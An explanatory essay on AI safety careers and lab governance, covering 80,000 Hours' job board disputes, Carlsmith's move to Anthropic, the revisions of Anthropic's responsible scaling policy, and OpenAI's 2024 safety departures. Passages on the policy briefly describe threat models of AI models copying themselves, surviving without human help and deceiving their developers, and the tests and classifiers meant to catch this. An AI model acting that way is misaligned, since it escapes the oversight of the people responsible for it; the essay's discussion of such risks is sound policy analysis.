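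Some people object to certain lab jobs but not others. Mowshowitz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is reasonable to do safety work at a lab, provided the applicant has checked that the work is real and won't end up advancing capabilities. But he thought it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to help build frontier models for the sake of career capital or influence. He said that hundreds or low thousands of people do that dangerous work, and advised against becoming one of them. Rogero and 80,000 Hours recommend many of the same alternatives, including RAND, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and government institutes.

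### A calculation with invented numbers

Some made-up figures help to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a hire's safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by *s*, but also brings powerful AI forward by *d* days, and each lost day adds *c* to the chance of catastrophe. The net benefit is then:

*s* − *d* × *c*

Suppose *s* is 2 millionths, *c* is 50 millionths and *d* is 0.01 days (about a quarter of an hour). The speed-up then does 0.5 millionths of harm, and the net benefit is 1.5 millionths. A less useful researcher, with an *s* of 0.2 millionths and the same *d*, does a net harm of 0.3 millionths. Someone whose views drift after a few years at the company could go from the first case to the second while doing the same job.

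The result depends heavily on *c*, the amount by which each day of delay to AI reduces the chance of catastrophe. If *c* is 50 millionths, a year's delay would cut that chance by about 1.8 percentage points. The better researcher breaks even when *c* is 200 millionths, or about 7.3 points for a year's delay. Anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by more than that should turn the job down, even if they would be good at it. 80,000 Hours suggests that *c* could be lower than it looks, because progress might later come in a more dangerous rush if the world keeps accumulating computing power while AI research slows.

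The 1-in-6,000 argument looks weaker in these terms. If 6,000 researchers contribute equally to a year of progress, one more researcher brings AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. If *c* is 50, the resulting harm is 3 millionths for each year of work, which is more than the benefit of the better researcher's safety work.

The calculation so far assumes that the job would otherwise go unfilled. Suppose the lab would instead have hired a runner-up with an *s* of 1.5 and the same *d*. The runner-up's net benefit would have been 1, so the better researcher adds only 0.5. If the better researcher could do work worth 1 at a nonprofit that had nobody else to hire, the nonprofit would be the better choice.

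The same adjustment can make a harmful job look acceptable. The weaker researcher's net effect was −0.3. If the runner-up had an *s* of 0.1 and the same *d*, their effect would have been −0.4, so taking the job improves things by 0.1. But if the runner-up is also a slower worker, and would have brought AI forward by only 0.008 days, both people have a net effect of −0.3 and the improvement disappears. This illustrates 80,000 Hours' objection that a better employee may also be better at the harmful part of the job.

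Nobody has good estimates of *s*, *d* or *c*, and the formula leaves out the credibility a company gains by hiring a respected researcher. The argument over 80,000 Hours' job board was mainly about that effect.

### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which used to describe its vacancies as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who later wrote the "moderate accelerationists" essay about Anthropic, complained to the staff about some of the board's AI safety listings. Ellen (2024) recounts in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that these included an IT support job at OpenAI and a product manager job at Anthropic. He guessed that at least half of the people who saw the listings didn't know much about either company's record, and suspected that few would read a long article of caveats before clicking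 through to apply.

80,000 Hours removed one software engineer listing because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first. Nine months later Ellen published his complaint. Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 guidance, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a job unrelated to safety.

Another forum user asked Ellen whether he would really prefer labs to have nobody working on safety. Ellen said he would rather they left "close-to-ceremonial" posts empty and were open about how recklessly they were scaling up. The other user thought even a powerless safety researcher could do some good by talking to capabilities researchers over lunch, keeping a record of ignored warnings and blowing the whistle if necessary. Ellen replied that he would have more hope if any of them actually blew the whistle.

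In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon, used his post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* to ask for the removal of all OpenAI jobs. He wrote that OpenAI had broken a promise of computing power for its alignment team and had used contracts that stopped former staff from criticising it. He accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a strong will might be right to work there, but he didn't think a job board should be sending newcomers to OpenAI.

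Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, said he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and had already limited the board's OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. Security jobs were the easiest to defend, because even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and the rest of the world is safer if it succeeds. Barnes said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

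Arnold asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI had labelled an ordinary job "alignment". He thought there was a 60% chance that one job advertised this way was mostly capabilities work. Barnes judged jobs by the team's stated purpose, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that made safety a smaller part of its stated goal. That test is reasonable, but it takes a year to work, and Arnold argued that OpenAI had already broken its word.

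Another commenter questioned who the listings were for, arguing that anyone capable of valuable safety work at OpenAI has already heard of it, so a listing mostly affects people who are hesitating, and the implied approval of 80,000 Hours persuades them. I find this argument hard to answer for OpenAI in general, though a security engineer in another industry may not know that a lab has a suitable opening.

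Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, proposed separating employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse from those where it only saw useful jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong team, wanted 80,000 Hours to act more like a credit rating agency and publish harsh judgements when it held them. He drafted a notice comparing taking a safety job at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing harm. Cotton-Barratt softened the wording but kept the tobacco comparison. Barnes changed the notices on the job board and said he would think about how to avoid implying endorsement.

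In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and marked all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". This restriction would have addressed much of Ellen's 2023 complaint, since IT support and product jobs no longer qualify. Arnold did not get the delisting he asked for. The board's directory describes the three companies in the same words and doesn't indicate that its staff trust one of them less.

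### Carlsmith's decision

When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he published his reasons along with a long list of objections to them. He thought Anthropic might be the best place for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, because the company wanted help with the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and his background suited that work. He had also written about AI from a distance for years and wanted to see how the people most likely to put alignment plans into practice work.

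He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since it can test safety practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation from a position outsiders lack. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he was less sure of this judgment than he would have liked, and it didn't settle the question. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

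Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that he had chosen the wrong problem, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help much with those. He also recognised that lab staff may find it hard to speak freely. Anthropic agreed that he could publish whatever he liked about AI in his own name, and that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He still expected informal pressure, and said that if he ended up writing much less than he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

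He was less protected against his colleagues' influence on his opinions. He had published his main views before joining and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, but he refused to promise that he would never adopt its views. He also worried that his move would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, which was partly why he wrote the post.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking Anthropic shares, arguing that someone who helps to judge whether Claude is safe should not lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to keep the decision under review. An Anthropic employee said that the value of the shares hardly affected their judgement, and another reader pointed out that people tend not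 to notice this sort of influence. Someone else repeated an argument from an earlier discussion, that having friends and colleagues who all believe in something probably distorts a person's judgement more than shares do. That reader thought the argument might be true, but concluded that people in Carlsmith's position should refuse the shares and also plan for the influence of their colleagues.

Carlsmith's concessions about the industry are close to what MIRI says. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan. In his view, the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will do it anyway. He supports a properly designed global ban, but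 had not signed a public statement calling for one because he wanted to think through the statement's condition about public support. He could imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith and Rogero agree about most of the danger. Rogero concludes that another researcher at a lab will hardly improve the odds. Carlsmith doesn't want to rely entirely on governments stopping the race, and thinks people will need to know how to make advanced AI safe even if governments do stop it for a while.

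### How many safety people work at Anthropic?

Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic was taking too much of the safety community's talent. When too many people work at one company, they may start to think alike or hesitate to criticise it, and a mistake by that company would affect more of the field. He decided to join even though it would add to this concentration, because the job he wanted was there.

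In an exchange on LessWrong, Habryka estimated that more than half of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic, and put the figure at around 55%. He had counted them in spreadsheets over several years and run the number past other people. When he listed organisations and their full-time safety staff, he got a figure well above half, which he thought was an overcount. The person he was arguing with was sceptical, especially if the total included people in non-technical jobs.

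The estimate leaves out researchers with no connection to effective altruism, such as many academics and government scientists, and gives extra weight to people Habryka considers especially able. It therefore does not mean that Anthropic employs half of everyone working on AI safety. Habryka gave no breakdown in the exchange, so readers could not check the names or the weights.

In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board showed the number of openings for 27 entries, about 280 jobs in all. Anthropic had 14% of them, and the three labs together had about a third. These numbers can't refute Habryka's figure, because vacancies are a poor guide to where people already work, some of the jobs were in fields such as biosecurity, and the board showed no number for several AI safety organisations. They do show that most of the openings on the board were outside the labs.

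## Responsible scaling policies

The good a safety team can do inside a lab depends on how the company responds to its warnings. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first lab to publish rules for such cases, which it called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Scaling means building more capable models, mainly by training them with more computing power. The policy required Anthropic to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that requirement.

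### How the first policy worked

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came largely from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of how capable a model it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR didn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and described RSPs as a first step that worried labs could take by themselves.

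Anthropic (2023) modelled its version loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's grades of precaution for handling dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to give anyone much help. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic left ASL-4 mostly undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

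Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. The company said explicitly that this committed it to pause whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

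For biological weapons, a model would reach Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic would judge a model by its underlying knowledge, even if the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. It still counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous abilities for less than 1% of the cost of training it, since a thief who stole the model could do the same.

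The company also needed early warning of danger because it could not test a model continuously during training. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It tried to design tests that a model would fail well before it became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model would start failing a test at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. If it just passes at 99 units, its next test comes by 396, before it becomes dangerous. The scheme works in theory as long as the margin really is sixfold.

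If a test gave a warning and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would put that security in place and continue training. Otherwise it would stop training and investigate. If it decided the test had been too sensitive, it had to write a better one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the ASL-3 threshold, training would stay stopped until the security was in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. Anthropic could release a model only if leading experts had also spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get useful help from it and failed.

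Anthropic could depart from its commitments in two ways. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided the company published the change first. Anthropic also said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. A footnote specified that equally dangerous models from other companies would not justify loosening the rules.

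### What people expected in 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI, made the most ambitious case for it. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) argues that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to get it written into RSPs. Hubinger described one way that things could then go well. Labs would promise to stop at particular capabilities, and governments would turn the promises into law. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand a model's internals well enough to rule out deception. Once models became capable of taking over, each lab would have to rule out deception in its own models or stop until it could.

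Hubinger said he did not necessarily expect this. He did expect labs to sign up more readily because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and companies give up future profits more easily than present ones. That is a good reason to expect signatures, but it also means the hard decision comes later, when those profits are no longer distant.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely and that voluntary RSPs would make good regulation easier to pass. He would have had significant reservations if he had thought otherwise. He estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk from AI about tenfold, and his main worry was whether companies would adopt good ones and carry them out. He believed that a durable global pause, covering computer hardware too, would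 reduce the risk further but would be very hard to achieve. He also noted that Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy by itself, and he wanted independent oversight.

One reader found the tenfold figure wild. The reader thought most of the uncertainty about AI is over how hard alignment is, and that a pause of a few years wouldn't do much about that. The reader guessed that even a strong international treaty would only lower the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely hard, a very good RSP would in effect require a much longer pause. He added that he was "absolutely imagining" international regulation when he gave the figure, so he was not claiming that one company's voluntary rules could reduce the risk that much.

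Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, would have gone much further. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be an immediate global pause on developing more capable AI and better algorithms and on building the most useful chips. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people developed more capable AI soon. But campaigning for a full pause might produce a partial one. If governments banned large training runs but not chip production, for example, progress could be extremely fast when the ban ended.

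Holden Karnofsky saw RSPs as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept. He thought the most valuable step was to get agreement on the need to prepare for a pause at all, and that people could argue about the exact conditions afterwards. He opened his post on RSPs by disclosing his stake in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

Karnofsky's readers on the EA Forum were divided. Geoffrey Miller thought surveys showed that the public would back a strongly enforced global pause, and that moral stigma could shut down the industry without any law. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the public would still back a pause once it knew the details, because stopping chip production for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. Greg Colbourn, whose views on the danger were close to Karnofsky's, asked how much the conflict of interest explained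 Karnofsky's preference for RSPs over an immediate pause.

The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he complained that Anthropic's policy did not define an acceptable level of risk. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the annual chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000, whereas Anthropic said only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to escape, which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1%, and some were as high as 5%.

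Anthropic has run models with ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, so about a year and a half of the period those forecasts covered has now passed. That is too little time to test them well, because even at a risk of 5% a year there was a 93% chance of getting this far.

Campos also disliked what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company that considers itself responsible race ahead to stop worse companies. He argued that every lab sees itself as one of the good ones, so the clause "is effectively killing commitments". He recognised that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, the emergency exception, but he did not expect labs to adopt ambitious RSPs unless governments forced them to.

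Nate Soares and many campaigners for a pause also opposed RSPs. Some critics called them safety-washing and feared that politicians would hear the word "responsible" and conclude that companies had dealt with the danger. In an early LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka doubted that the commitments would ever make Anthropic stop scaling. A defender pointed out that a company whose safeguards are ready in time never has to stop, so the lack of a pause would not by itself prove the policy had failed.

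By early 2025 the critics had the stronger argument about voluntary promises. One commenter looking back at Hubinger's post thought it mostly reasonable, but doubted that companies would unilaterally pause until they were reasonably safe. The commenter noted that even Anthropic had not yet written requirements for ASL-4, and thought most companies were unlikely to have reasonable policies if powerful AI came soon. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step in his plan.

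### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records these changes:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ended the sixfold margin and the fixed list of tests. Anthropic instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. |
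| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added new thresholds for weapons and AI research. Dropped the promise to define each safety level by the time models reached the one below. |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security has to prevent. |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the duty to pause alone. Added risk reports and a safety roadmap. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause when no rule requires it. |
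| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for automated AI research. Cut the number of staff entitled to completely unredacted risk reports. |

The first three revisions of Anthropic's policy kept its main commitment, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced a more flexible approach but kept the commitment, and the first sentence of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeated it.

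When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The review is still on the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The most important lapse was that, in one subject, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin that was supposed to let the company stop in time. Anthropic's methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

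Anthropic also replaced one of its two original triggers. Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself would have counted as ASL-3. In version 2.0, the same result only prompted further tests, because the company no longer believed this level of ability needed ASL-3 safeguards. This may well have been the right judgement, but it also fits Campos's complaint that thresholds without a stated level of risk are easy to move.

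But the policy did change what Anthropic did. Before releasing models that might help someone with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon, the company had to build classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's, and some companies built classifiers of their own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, says such frameworks served as a foundation for new rules in California, New York and the European Union. Hubinger and Christiano had predicted something like this. But the rules require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less than the compulsory stop in Hubinger's plan.

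### What replaced the duty to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. For AI that can automate research, they include security that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers, and internal controls strong enough to stop a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic says it will work towards these standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

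Anthropic may still have to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, and Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not stop.

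These rules do not require Anthropic to stop in a close race against careless rivals, the race that both MIRI and many at Anthropic fear. Version 1.0 would have required the company to stop even then, unless it changed the policy or declared an emergency.

The main new obligation is to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its models, say how well its safeguards work, and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must analyse the competition and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The policy now allows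 an excuse close to the one the 2023 footnote ruled out, but requires the company to make it publicly.

Independent experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the overall risk. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. These conditions are strict, but no model met the test for compulsory review when version 3.0 came out. The April revision was an improvement because it allowed the Trust to demand a review of any report.

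The July revision reduced another check. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show the final, unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version hid too much. It now must show the complete text to at least 200 employees, a small part of the workforce, while the others see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

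The policy also includes a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. By April the company had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is fairly easy, so the later goals will be a better test of whether the roadmap works.

Version 3.0 resembles what Campos asked for in 2023. He wanted labs to admit that their voluntary measures might not be enough, to publish separately the rules they thought would be enough, and to promise to follow those rules if their competitors did. Anthropic has now done a version of each. It has not adopted the other half of his proposal, in which an independent body would choose forecasters to quantify the risk.

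### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, admitted that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but those tests weren't enough to show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

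Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the later safeguards looked impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, according to which security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

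The most important reason was Anthropic's view that the danger to the world depends on what all the developers in the race do. If one careful company stopped and the others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

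Karnofsky, by now at Anthropic, defended the change the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), making clear that he was speaking for himself. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". Besides the race, he was concerned about incentives. If a company must stop when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, while its rivals carry on, everyone involved in the decision has a motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it, and this may corrupt the measurements the rule depends on.

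An announcement two weeks earlier gives this argument some support. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A sceptic can read the announcement as evidence that the company changed the rule just as it was about to matter.

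Another solution to the incentive problem is to let an outside party decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Christiano's wish for independent oversight and Campos's panel of forecasters both reflected this idea. Version 3.0 leaves the decision with Anthropic, which still has a motive to decide that a model is not yet "highly capable", because calling it highly capable can require the company to delay and submit to outside review. The motive is weaker than before only because that finding now burdens the company less.

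### Was it a promise?

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

The closest thing to that warning in version 1.0 was the emergency exception, which concerned a clearly bad actor and an imminent global catastrophe, with governments consulted first. A reader would not have taken it to cover ordinary competition with other American labs. However, Anthropic said from the start that the document would change, and it followed the published procedure to change it.

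What Anthropic's staff and advisers told outsiders matters as much as the policy's wording. The clearest public example is a post by Hubinger, who had helped to draft the policy. He told people deciding whether to campaign for a pause that RSPs were the better way to get one, and described labs getting "blocked on scaling" until they could show that their models were safe. He said that governments would have to require this, so he did not promise that Anthropic would stop alone forever. But a reader who chose to support RSPs instead of campaigning for a pause would reasonably have expected Anthropic, the first company to commit, to keep its commitment until governments made it compulsory.

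Zvi Mowshowitz sees this as a breach of trust, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He expects the new document to have some influence on what the company does, but he sees flexibility as its basic design principle, so he pays less attention than usual to its exact wording.

Mowshowitz's complaint holds even if Anthropic's reasons are good. A company can discover that a commitment was unwise, but the people who took jobs there or defended it because of that commitment can't undo those decisions. Since Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment before it had become very burdensome, outsiders also have little reason to assume that the company would keep a conditional one when the burden is heavy.

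In April Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause in any circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or release to make its models safer, even where no rule applies. This statement is candid, and it leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### The policy and the pace of AI

In essays later in 2026, Amodei took up the other half of the new policy, persuading governments to require of every company what Anthropic would not do alone. In September he called for the industry to slow down, though he opposes a general pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

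The proposal is consistent with version 3.0, in which Anthropic said that outside bodies should govern all frontier developers. It differs from version 1.0, released in 2023, in that a waiting period ends on a fixed date, whereas a pause under version 1.0 lasted until the safeguards were ready. A waiting period helps only if the lab can use the time to find and fix the problem, though the proposed power to block training could cover the cases where it can't.

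The six-week delay of a frontier model announced on 30 November 2026 was shorter than the waiting period Amodei had proposed and well within the "several-month model lead" he had claimed for Anthropic in October. Such a delay is weak evidence about what a company would do in a close race, because a leader can wait six weeks and still be ahead. It also matters whether training stops, because a company that only postpones a release can keep using the model for its own research.

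The threshold for automated research will probably be a harder test. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective compute, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

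The outside estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year is not enough to show that the company crossed the threshold. Under the policy, the speed must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI is making research dramatically faster but other factors are slowing it down by as much. Each condition has a sensible purpose, since Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and not just one year of fast progress. Together, though, they leave the company a great deal of room to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold.

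## OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and nondisparagement agreements

Outsiders usually learn whether a lab keeps its safety promises from people who work there. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's main team for aligning superintelligence resigned, and the company broke up the team. The same week, a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between signing a nondisparagement agreement and losing shares they had already earned. Within weeks, outsiders also learned that Anthropic had used milder agreements of this kind.

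### The 20% promise

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that they had no way to control it. Existing methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are.

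The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of computing power to put it to work on aligning stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected an earlier version of this idea in 2022. The team intended to check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests caught the worst of them. It gave itself four years, and would count the problem as solved only if it could also convince other researchers. That month the entrepreneur Liron Shapira was already arguing for a pause in an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

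OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, a half-dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that much. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team got a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

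The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year for a total of 20, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. A team that got 2 units in its first year would have received a tenth of what it was promised under the first reading, but been on schedule under the last. The promise also covered only the chips that OpenAI already had, which would make up a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more.

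Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that OpenAI deprived the team of computing power, and weaker evidence that it had broken its promise by May 2024. OpenAI might still have provided most of the promised computing power in the fourth year, but the promise was of little use to the team because the company disbanded it in the first year.

### Two resignations

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said that without him, the team had no one with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, which would make the crisis a smaller part of the explanation and reflect worse on the original promise.

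Both leaders left in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, in a way that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

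OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of its Superalignment team, about 25 people. It said it had begun integrating their work more deeply into its other research teams weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That approach is reasonable if tests reveal dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team because it thought tests might not reveal it in systems much smarter than people.

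In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff in April, estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety researchers had gone. Fortune (2024) listed eight of them, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo was by then one of OpenAI's best-known critics, and researchers change jobs for many reasons, but a loss on that scale in a few months is hard to explain as ordinary turnover.

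### What the exit papers said

Many of those who left did not say why. William Saunders, who resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked. On the day Leike explained his own departure, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox, reported one reason for the silence. Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its nondisparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for life, and the agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

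Equity is a share in the company, and it vests when an employee has worked long enough to own it. At a start-up, it can be worth far more than the salary. Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise of silence, but OpenAI asked for that promise in return for letting them keep equity that had already vested. An employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

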